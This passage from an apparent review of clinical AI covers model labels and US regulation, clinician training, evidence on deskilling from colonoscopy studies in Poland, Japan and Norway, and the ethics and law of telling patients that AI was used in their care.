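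The story leaves out the figures, which matter more than the explanation. A model that raises enough alarms will easily find cases that doctors miss. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 infants at a clinic for high-risk babies have cerebral palsy, and that the doctors recognise 70 of them early. Flagging half of all the infants at random would find about 15 of the 30 that the doctors missed.

Suppose the model finds 20 of those 30 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 unaffected infants. Of the 110 extra infants it flags, 18% have the condition. If the alert leads to another examination and closer follow-up, flagging them is worthwhile for most families. If the model instead wrongly flags 450, only about 4% of the extra infants have the condition, which is little better than the random computer would do.

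With the better figures, a clinician can justify using the model without being able to explain it. About one in five or six of the children it flags turns out to be affected, which is the reason to examine them again, and the eventual diagnosis rests on the examination, the scans and the child's development. The case is harder when the second examination is normal, because cerebral palsy can take many months to show and the model's flag is then the only evidence. The flag would justify keeping the child under review and perhaps starting physiotherapy, which carries little risk, but not telling the parents that their child has cerebral palsy.

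The risk of misuse and concerns about regulation are not equally good reasons for leaving the model unused. Misuse is a real danger, since staff might treat a flag as a diagnosis or use the model on infants unlike those in the tests. But Jabbour's results suggest that an explanation would do little to prevent this, and a rule about what happens after a flag would do more. Opacity alone does not prevent regulatory approval, since authorities in Europe and the United States have approved many neural networks that read medical images, though this model may have lacked other evidence that a regulator would want.

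Clinicians also have to justify leaving a tool unused. Unmeasured false alarms are a good reason not to use it until somebody has had time to measure them, but being unable to explain the model is a poor reason if it has done well in a proper test. The stroke project's final requirements included both a system that was not a black box and a randomised trial to see whether patients whose doctors used the tool were less disabled 90 days after a stroke.

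### Labels, and what American rules require

If clinicians mainly need a model's track record, it has to be easy for them to find. In 2020 the Duke team behind Sepsis Watch proposed a one-page "model facts" label, based on the information that comes with a medicine. It covers what the model predicts and from which data, how well it performed, how to use it and when not to. The label for the sepsis model warns against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, because Duke had not tested it there.

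Several failures described so far in this debate were of a kind that a good label could have prevented.

| Entry on the label | What it would have told clinicians |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model predicts | The cost algorithm predicted spending, not illness |
| Inputs and timing | Epic's second sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count |
| Results at the threshold in use | How many flagged patients at this hospital are ill |
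| Results by patient group | Whether an unflagged patient in a small group needs a closer look |
| Version and date of last check | Whether an upgrade has changed which patients it flags |

A label can go out of date, a busy nurse may never open it, and figures from the developer's hospital may be wrong for the ward.

HHS, the US federal health department, certifies patient record software. A rule it issued in 2024, known as HTI-1, required suppliers of certified software to disclose 31 items of information about the predictive models they supply, including the intended use, uses to avoid, inputs, external validation, measures of performance and fairness, and the schedule for updates. The rule took effect for these tools at the start of 2025. It set no minimum standard, so a supplier could comply by disclosing mediocre results, and it did not cover a chatbot on a doctor's own phone. In December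 2025 HHS proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in its certification rules. Hospitals therefore can't count on federal law for this information and would be wise to require it in their contracts.

The other approach concerns which software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. In 2022 the FDA recommended ways to support this review, including a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, and a warning when a patient's data are missing. In January 2026 it relaxed other parts of its guidance, for instance by tolerating some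 software that gives a single recommendation when only one makes clinical sense. The review condition is in the statute and remains.

The law relies on clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation when they can, and to notice when it is bad. Jabbour's study casts doubt on this assumption, though it concerned images. A closer parallel is the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, in which physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. The legal condition would be safer if it depended on tests of whether typical users catch errors, rather than on whether they can see the information.

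### What clinicians are taught and what they ask for

The AMA adopted a policy in late 2025 to expand AI training from medical school onwards. It promised model learning objectives and teaching materials, and said it would press for funding to train the teachers. It already offers a free seven-part online series on the ethics, evidence and uses of AI in medicine. John Whyte, its chief executive, compared the subject to anatomy and said students must understand how AI tools work, as well as their limitations and potential. The policy is a statement of intent and includes no figures on how many physicians have had any training.

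Clinicians tend to ask for something more specific than a general course. Participants in the stroke workshops wanted to know in which cases they could use a system, how certain its outputs were, what data the developers had used and what claims about its performance meant. Explainability was among the issues they raised most often, but their reasons for wanting it included "sanity checks" and reassurance for families, which a track record can partly provide. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* similarly contrasts engineers, who want to see the inner workings to fix faults, with clinicians, who want to know whether an output makes clinical sense.

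Some teaching about explanations is still worthwhile because clinicians will meet them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* proposes that a practitioner should be able to read a heat map alongside a radiology report and name a limitation of the method. It suggests testing this with annotated images and written tasks. Testing is important because clinicians are poor judges of their own understanding. In one of the stronger studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists worked with six types of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood an output.

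General training did not fully protect the Pakistani physicians, so a hospital would do well to add practice with the specific tool, as Gaube and colleagues suggest. For a sepsis tool, staff could spend an hour on a dozen past cases from their own ward, learning what share of the tool's alerts there are right, which inputs it lacks and what a missing score means. The hospital could give a short quiz a month later to check whether staff remembered, and repeat the session whenever the model changed.

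## Loss of skill among clinicians who use the tools

Practice on past cases can show clinicians where a tool goes wrong, but they must still be able to do the task themselves to catch its mistakes on the ward. Cabitza and colleagues feared in 2017 that reliance on machines would erode that ability, but had no studies that followed clinicians over time. Later studies of this kind in colonoscopy have produced conflicting results.

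### Losing a skill, never learning it, and exchanging it

*Deskilling* is a clinician's loss of an ability through practising it less. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, connect it with a change in the job from diagnosing patients to approving a model's recommendations. The obvious cause is less repetition, but clinicians who can still do the task may also look less carefully because they expect the software to point out anything important. An ability that fades from disuse should decline slowly and need retraining, whereas attention could slip within weeks and return once the tool is gone.

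Trainees face a different risk, which many clinicians call *never-skilling*. Trainees learn when they commit to a wrong diagnosis and a senior doctor explains why it is wrong, and they lose that chance if they start from the software's list of possible diagnoses. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. Never-skilling is also harder to detect than deskilling, because the trainee has no earlier performance to compare with. A trainee can also learn the tool's errors as if they were facts. HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025), a forum post about an article in *The Lancet*, calls this *mis-skilling*.

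Some doctors prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "loss", including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study below. If software helps a doctor spot growths in the bowel, the doctor might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. That could be a good exchange, but supervising a tool often relies on the skill it replaces. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, notes that they need to be competent without the software to recognise when it is wrong. The review found no direct evidence that sonographers are losing that competence.

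Evidence was scarce everywhere until recently. The 22 papers in Natali's systematic review were interviews, reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer. Software can now mark suspected growths on the live video.

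Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 for a randomised trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so doctors who had become used to it often worked without it. The researchers compared those examinations with ones from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

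| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. If the software caused the fall, then in about one patient in 17, doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier.

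The most serious objection is that doctors became busier and may have hurried. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, doing 1,382 examinations in the second period compared with 795 in the first. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Hurry would also explain why the detection rate with the software on was no higher than the rate before it was introduced. But the figures also fit Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion that trials have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse.

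The patients also differed between the two periods. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common after 60. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the rate. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, thinks the statistical adjustment probably left some of these differences uncorrected. Chance may also have played a part, because unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and the two centres that began with the highest rates had the largest falls.

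*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes a weaker objection, that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a statistically significant fall in the average number of adenomas per examination. But that average did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. This is a drop of about a fifth, similar to the drop in the detection rate, but the average is a noisier measure. The figure for advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, is more reassuring because it stayed at about 0.06, though there were too few of them to rule out a substantial change.

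Budzyń and colleagues also make an argument that counts against their title. In response to the concern that the doctors' skills might have changed for unrelated reasons, they say that such experienced people were unlikely to change much in a short time. That is sensible, but it also makes it unlikely that the software changed their skills much. A doctor with 28 years' experience doesn't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but may well start to look less carefully. An eye-tracking experiment they cite found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when the software was on. If the fall was real, a lapse of attention seems a better explanation than a loss of ability. In their reply to the letters, they describe the study as hypothesis-generating.

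### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese hospital that put the software in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed 4,712 matched patients from 2021 to 2023. Detection rates did not decline in the rooms without the software. In those rooms, doctors who had started with high rates improved, and those who had started with low rates stayed the same. This is the closest match to the Polish design, since doctors kept working both with and without the software. However, three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill.

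Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Norway's national registry records polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so the detection rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

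| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither the experienced nor the less experienced doctors did significantly worse after the software was removed. The less experienced doctors are a poor test of deskilling, because by the last phase they had been doing colonoscopies for about 17 months longer and should have improved anyway. The experienced doctors are a better test, but the margin of error for their result runs from about 23% to 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the one found in Poland is possible.

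Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's researchers, suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A habit of relying on it could wear off once doctors stop using the software. That would fit a lapse of attention, and the problem would be most serious in hospitals where a tool is available only some of the time.

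No later study has reproduced the fall seen in the Polish study, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, still rates it as a signal from a single study with a weak design. Colonoscopy is also the only clinical task with much evidence of this kind. Few studies have measured whether doctors who ask a chatbot for possible diagnoses every day get worse at thinking of them on their own.

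### Helping weaker performers and teaching them

The Norwegian trial also shows that a tool can help less experienced clinicians. They found a polyp in 216 of 678 examinations without the software and in 257 of 651 with it, a gain of nearly eight percentage points, while the experienced doctors did not improve. But the less experienced group did not clearly learn from using the software. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the group's detection rate after the software was removed was about the same as at the start.

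Colonoscopy software may help inexperienced doctors more than it helps doctors who perform poorly. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, a study at one hospital, trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of examinations with software and 27.2% without. Doctors with low detection rates found them in about 20% either way. The software can't mark a growth that the camera never shows, so it may not help a doctor who inspects the bowel carelessly. However, the low-rate group had only two doctors.

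Other tools seem to teach skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, learners used a surgical robot to practise stitching wounds in a kidney outside the body. One group saw the path that an expert's instruments would take. That group also did better in three sessions without the guidance, and outperformed the others on six key measures at the final test. These learners still made every stitch themselves, whereas detection software does part of the looking for the clinician.

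A school experiment described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) supports this distinction. High-school students who could use generative AI freely did better in mathematics practice, but when they later worked alone, they did worse than students who had never had it. An AI tutor designed to support learning step by step largely avoided this harm. Mathematics homework is very different from clinical work, but the result suggests that the design of a tool matters more for learning than whether a trainee has one.

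### Why the loss of a skill might harm patients

Having a clinician make the final decision, which hospitals often cite in defense of a tool, protects patients only if the clinician can tell when the tool is wrong. Clinicians who lose that ability may not notice, because the tool's good results hide the decline. The ethical worry is that patients will depend on a safeguard that has stopped working without anyone realizing it.

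Clinicians also need their skills when a tool is unavailable, because computer systems break down and hospitals stop using products. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried detection software for three months and dropped it because the detection rate was no higher with it (40.1%) than without it (41.8%). Natali and colleagues add that a hospital can become fragile if none of its staff remember how to work without a system.

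Loss of skill can harm patients even when the tool is reliable, contrary to the usual reply to this concern. Suppose that 1,000 patients with a certain disease come to a hospital each year, and the tool detects it in 950 of them. A skilled clinician working alone would detect it in 800, and one whose skill had faded would detect it in 600. When they check the tool's work, the skilled clinician finds 20 of the 50 patients it missed, and the other finds five.

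| Patients found, of 1,000 | Skilled clinician | Clinician whose skill has faded |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 970 | 955 |
| Without the tool | 800 | 600 |

The reply is right that patients do better overall with the tool, since a less skilled clinician using it would diagnose 955 of them a year and a skilled clinician without it would diagnose 800. But because of the loss of skill, 15 more patients a year go undiagnosed. If the tool were out of use for one month, the skilled clinician would diagnose 67 of that month's roughly 83 patients and the less skilled clinician 50. That difference of 17 patients is slightly larger than the 15 missed in a whole year because the less skilled clinician fails to catch the tool's mistakes.

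Physicians have given up many skills without regret. They once tasted urine to diagnose diabetes, but they no longer need that skill, because a laboratory test is almost always available and checking it doesn't require a sense of taste. The loss of skill in open gallbladder surgery is more worrying. Surgeons now remove most gallbladders through small incisions, but when bleeding or scarring makes this unsafe, they have to switch to the older open operation. Many younger surgeons have seldom done it, so they are least prepared for the most difficult cases.

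Reading electrocardiograms is a closer parallel to the concern about machine learning. Machines have printed interpretations on these heart tracings for decades, and the *Lancet* article cites evidence that doctors' skills have declined as a result. The machines sometimes make mistakes, and only someone who can read the tracing will catch them.

These examples suggest that a hospital can safely let clinicians lose a skill if another method is always available and nobody needs the skill to check that method. Reading scans and diagnosing patients don't meet the second condition. With ambient scribes, clinicians can lose typing speed without harm, but deciding what belongs in a note is part of thinking about the patient. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating these products, describes a loss of engagement as plausible, though it argues by analogy with decision support and aviation.

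### How many clinicians are worried

In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians reported at least some concern about skill loss. For *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as bronchoscopes. Of these, 73% worried that routine AI use would erode existing skills, and 83% that it would stop trainees from developing them. Most (87%) also thought AI had high clinical potential in their field.

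Most of the pulmonologists worked in hospitals that had hardly begun to use AI, so their answers are expectations, not reports of lost skills. Marchi and Corbetta also chose the 150 people they invited, and asked them to agree or disagree with statements about the risk, a format that tends to produce agreement. Only 38% already knew the term automation bias, but 81% considered it clinically relevant after reading a definition.

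The Polish study probably accounts for some of the concern, and later papers sometimes overstate the strength of its evidence. Marchi and Corbetta call it the first "prospective" demonstration of deskilling attributable to AI, but it was retrospective and could not establish that AI was the cause.

### Keeping the skill

The most popular remedy is regular practice without the tool. In Marchi and Corbetta's survey, 84% wanted training sessions without AI, and 70% supported governance rules such as a minimum number of unaided procedures. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend unaided practice, in routine work or in simulation. The idea is familiar from aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

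The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing this remedy, but their results conflict. The Polish doctors worked without the software in nearly half of their examinations, far more often than any hospital is likely to require. If they lost skill anyway, occasional sessions without the tool would do little to preserve it. The Japanese hospital had a similar mix of examinations with and without the software and saw no decline.

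Switching off a tool that works also leaves some patients worse off. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with detection software and 36.7% without it. At those rates, doctors working without the software would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 100. The difference may be much smaller for experienced doctors, who gained nothing from the software in Norway. Simulation avoids the problem, and 86% of the pulmonologists considered it important for maintaining competence.

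Training doctors without the software before giving them access to it is meant to prevent never-skilling. Pedersen and colleagues instead advise giving the software to trainees first, because they benefit most. This favours a trainee's current patients over those the same doctor will see ten years later. As a compromise, trainees could inspect each part of the bowel unaided and then go over it again with the software on. They would learn from anything it found on the second pass, which would restore the correction they otherwise lose. The second pass would lengthen the examination, and nobody seems to have tested this approach.

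Teachers propose something similar for chatbots. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* reports on DEFT-AI, a framework for supervisors published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trainee first gives a diagnosis and the evidence for it, and the supervisor then provides feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, want examiners to assess how trainees reason without aids as well as whether they reach the right answer. They acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on deskilling in health care, and they report no trial of their remedies. The purpose of having trainees answer first is practice, although answering first did little to protect physicians from bad advice in the experiments on reliance.

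Periodic testing appeals to many clinicians, and 78% of the pulmonologists wanted long-term monitoring of performance. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals record results with and without AI separately. Monitoring an individual doctor this way is difficult, because reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would take roughly 800 unaided examinations by that doctor before the tool arrived and 800 afterwards, more than all 19 Polish doctors did together in either period. A hospital can monitor its doctors as a group much sooner, and it should record withdrawal times as well, so that it can distinguish hurried examinations from loss of skill.

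A better test of individual doctors would use recorded examinations in which experts have marked every growth. A few dozen recordings with many growths would provide far more information than the same number of ordinary patients, most of whom have no adenoma. Doctors who know they are being tested will look carefully, so this would measure their ability and not their everyday attention. If a department's doctors did well on the recordings while their everyday detection rate without the tool kept falling, the hospital would have reason to look at their workload and habits before retraining them.

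## Telling patients that a model was used

Few patients know when a clinician has used a model in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. Only 16% said that, as far as they knew, a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure. In the American Medical Association survey a few months earlier, over 80% of physicians said they used AI professionally. Some of that use, such as looking up research, may not affect any particular patient's care, but many of the 37% who said no provider had used AI are probably mistaken.

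*Disclosure* means telling patients that a clinician or hospital used a model. *Informed consent* means asking patients' permission after explaining what matters to the decision, such as the risks and alternatives. A clinician or hospital may have to do one without the other. A hospital might have to tell inpatients that software monitors their records for signs of sepsis, without having to ask each of them to agree. A surgeon must explain an operation's risks and get consent for it, but it is less clear that the surgeon must also say that a model helped to estimate those risks.

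### Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians have no ethical duty to tell patients that they used a model. The argument covers only models that support a clinician's decisions and do not change after release. It also leaves open whether telling patients would be better, even if saying nothing is not wrong. Hatherley disputes four arguments for a duty to disclose.

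The first argument for telling patients is that they should hear about serious risks, and models can be biased, fail on new kinds of patient and be fooled by tampered data. Hatherley thinks the danger of tampering is exaggerated, since the most likely motive is insurance fraud, and notes that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, which has shut down operating theatres. The other risks are real, but the people who can reduce them are developers, regulators and hospitals. Clinicians should not use a tool that is too unreliable, and telling the patient does not make it safer. Hatherley also sees a double standard in expecting clinicians to disclose a model's biases, because nobody expects them to disclose their own prejudices.

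The argument from the patient's right to decide comes from the philosophers Ploug and Holm. They hold that patients may refuse diagnosis or treatment planning that involves AI if they have rational concerns about how the technology will affect society, for instance that a few companies will monopolise it. Patients can only refuse if they know a model is involved. Hatherley objects that people have equally rational concerns about managed care, the American arrangement in which insurers control costs by limiting patients' choice of doctors and treatments, and nobody thinks patients can opt out of it for that reason. Refusal also gets harder to honour as manufacturers build models into MRI and ECG machines, because a hospital would need a second set of equipment.

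Information is *material* if a reasonable patient would consider it significant for the decision. Findley and colleagues argue that the use of a model is material because many patients would decide differently if they knew. Hatherley has several answers:

- A model is one influence on a doctor among many. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen compares it to a half-remembered lecture or the doctor's last 30 patients, which doctors don't list.
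- Patients' preferences can't create a duty by themselves. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but the doctor would not owe them that information.
- People often distrust algorithms, but in 2024 Hatherley knew of no evidence that they distrust clinicians who use them.
- Avoiding an algorithm that does better than people is irrational, so a *reasonable* patient wouldn't do it.

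The last argument for disclosure concerns patients' autonomy, because models can have value judgements built into them. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments that lengthen life over those that make it more comfortable, and the insulin tool DreaMed Advisor Pro is designed to control blood sugar tightly, which can cause dangerous lows. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain the same kind of judgement, and that a clinician who knows what a tool favours can still talk through the options. If the model is opaque, disclosing its use doesn't help the clinician explain it.

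Hatherley concludes that most of the worries behind these arguments are about badly designed tools or tools that hospitals adopted too early. A duty to disclose could then do harm, because clinicians, hospitals and developers could try to avoid accountability by saying they had told the patient.

### Replies to Hatherley

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, also warn against using consent to justify a tool that lacks good evidence, though they accept that consent can make some otherwise wrong acts permissible. They describe how patients sign long forms at the front door of a clinic, usually without reading them, because the only alternative is to go elsewhere. They still see a role for consent. Once a tool has proved safe, effective and fair, they would distinguish uses that depend on a patient's preferences, such as talking to a mental health chatbot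 before a first appointment, from uses built into the hospital, such as a sepsis alert.

The fear that disclosure will shield hospitals from blame is reasonable when the disclosure is a signed form, but much less so when it is a sentence from the doctor. Hatherley gives no example of a hospital that has escaped blame this way. Disclosure can also make it easier to hold hospitals accountable. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 review, points out that patients who know AI contributed to a scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody else would notice.

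Experimental results also weaken some of Hatherley's reassurance about risk. Hatherley counts heat maps among the safeguards, but they barely helped clinicians in Jabbour's experiment. Hatherley suggests that distrust of algorithms may keep clinicians from acting on biased outputs, but most of Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong suggestions. These results indicate that the risks are larger than Hatherley allowed, but they don't show that telling patients would reduce them, so the main objection still stands.

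Hatherley's answer on materiality is weaker. Avoiding an algorithm is irrational only if the algorithm does better, and for many tools no hospital has checked. The comparison with a gay doctor fails for a similar reason, since a model's errors affect whether the diagnosis is right and a doctor's sexuality does not. A published reply, *Materiality and practicality* (2024), also finds fault with Hatherley's treatment of materiality, though it agrees that disclosure should not be mandatory, at least not up front. It adds that in a democracy, the fact that most people want to be told might be reason enough to require disclosure.

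Hatherley has argued both sides. A chapter of a longer work, *Data over dialogue* (2025), defends an ethical duty to disclose and finds the case for several narrow legal duties stronger than Cohen does.

### What disclosure does to trust

Clinicians who favour disclosure often say it builds trust, but most experiments so far have found that mentioning AI lowers it. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, a study of mental health care, thought openness was essential to the relationship, though they expected to decide for themselves when and how to tell patients.

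Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed fictional advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 American adults. The advertisements were alike except that some said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

| Rating | No mention of AI | Administrative | Diagnostic | Therapeutic |
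|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Participants rated doctors lower on every measure when the doctors used any of the three kinds of AI. The drops were small, at most about half a point, and did not differ significantly between the kinds of AI. Participants saw even a doctor who used AI only for paperwork as less competent. These ratings provide the evidence Hatherley found missing in 2024, because participants were judging the doctor rather than the algorithm.

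*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, another randomised survey experiment, had a similar result. Mentioning AI lowered respondents' trust in the doctor and their intention to seek help, among both Republicans and Democrats. Trust was highest when the doctor explicitly renounced AI. This gives clinicians an unwelcome incentive to stay silent about using AI, since disclosing it slightly lowers patients' trust.

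But an advertisement is a poor model of a consultation. The participants had never met the doctor, and a doctor who mentions AI on a billboard may seem to be selling something. Reis and colleagues suggest that doctors explain why they use the tool and how it benefits the patient, which is hard to do in an advertisement. This design also cannot test what happens when patients find out later that their own doctor used AI without telling them, which is what worries people who say disclosure protects trust.

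Patients reacted less negatively to disclosure when they had something specific to judge. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, satisfaction with replies to patients' messages did not fall much when the reply disclosed that AI was used. Participants preferred the shortest disclosure, "This message was written by Dr T. with the support of automated tools." It was also the vaguest, and a patient could read it without realising that a language model wrote the first draft.

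### What patients say they want

In the Pew survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI. The share who wanted to know varied with the task.

| AI used to... | Should tell me | Need not | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
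| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

Most respondents (63%) also wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. The democratic argument for a mandate rests on these majorities. But respondents gave up nothing by answering yes, and more than half wanted to hear about scheduling software, so it is hard to tell from their answers which disclosures patients would spend part of a short appointment on.

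Patients sound less certain about disclosure when they can explain their views. One man in a focus group for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of his doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me", and compared him to a plumber. Another patient wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a small study, 28 participants (67%) thought it important to be told about every use of AI in their care, but some focus group participants were content not to be told when AI was used for scheduling.

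Survey results differ on whether patients are comfortable with AI. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, found that only about a quarter of US adults were comfortable with providers using it, and nearly a third were neutral. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports a Gallup poll in which over half were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. That condition probably explains much of the gap. In a Pew poll covered in CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, most people had qualms about AI for diagnosis and treatment.

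The same disclosure may reassure some patients and alarm others, because attitudes to AI also vary with experience and education. Handler and colleagues found that 37% of people who had used AI for their own health trusted it a lot to interpret test results, compared with 10% of those who hadn't. Among college graduates, 46% favoured physicians using AI for second opinions, compared with 15% of people without a high school diploma.

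Clinicians seem to overestimate patients' resistance to AI. Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, reports that 36% of primary care clinicians think their patients are comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the patients' own figure. On disclosure, the groups differ in emphasis. In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists wanted patients to be told at the point of care, while physicians feared overwhelming them and adding paperwork. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture.

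### Four cases

Hatherley's case against requiring disclosure is strongest for a sepsis score that runs in the background. Neither the patient nor the clinician can usually opt out, so there is nothing to consent to. Telling each patient about each alert would do harm because, at the 11% positive predictive value in Boston, staff would alarm eight patients without sepsis for every one who had it. A general notice on admission would satisfy anyone who wants to know, and if an alert leads to antibiotics, the clinician has to explain the suspected infection anyway.

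When a radiologist confirms what image-reading software found, the diagnosis rests on what the radiologist saw, and knowing about the software would seldom change a patient's decision. Eight in ten Americans still want to be told, and a line in the appointment letter or the report is easy to add. Telling patients matters more when the software also decides how many people look at the scan, as it did in the MASAI breast-screening trial. A woman might reasonably care about that even though the trial's results were good, so the screening leaflet should mention it.

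An ambient scribe needs consent mainly because it records a private conversation and sends it to a company's software, rather than because it uses machine learning. The patient may be saying things they have told nobody else. Hatherley's arguments don't apply because the scribe doesn't support a decision. Clinicians can easily honour a refusal by typing the note instead. They should ask before switching the scribe on, and tell the patient if the company will keep the recording or use it for anything besides writing the note.

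The hardest case is treatment advice that a language model drafted. If the doctor had already reached the same view and used the model only to word it, the model did little more than secretarial work. If the doctor read the draft, found it plausible and passed it on, the patient is relying on a source she doesn't know about, and may be paying for a judgement that nobody made. Cohen thinks a legal duty to disclose is likely to be strongest where the physician has no good grounds to believe the recommendation is right. Spector-Bagdady and London reply that such a physician should refrain from using the advice rather than ask for consent. That seems correct, but doctors who over-rely on a model seldom realise it, so a rule that depends on how carefully they checked will miss the patients who most need it. Disclosing every time is safer. The disclosure should include any value judgement the doctor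 can identify, because a patient learns more from being told that the plan puts living longer ahead of feeling well than from being told that a computer helped.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot that takes a history, but not when only the clinician sees the output. Article 7 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 goes further and requires disclosure whenever clinicians use AI in a patient's care, as the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains. The review recommends something between the two, with disclosure in proportion to how much the system influences diagnosis, treatment or counselling.

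American states have passed narrower laws that differ from each other. California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, requires providers to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. A message that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed needs no label. Since September 2025, Texas's SB 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the patient's record, to tell their patients. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 requires therapists to get written consent before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session.

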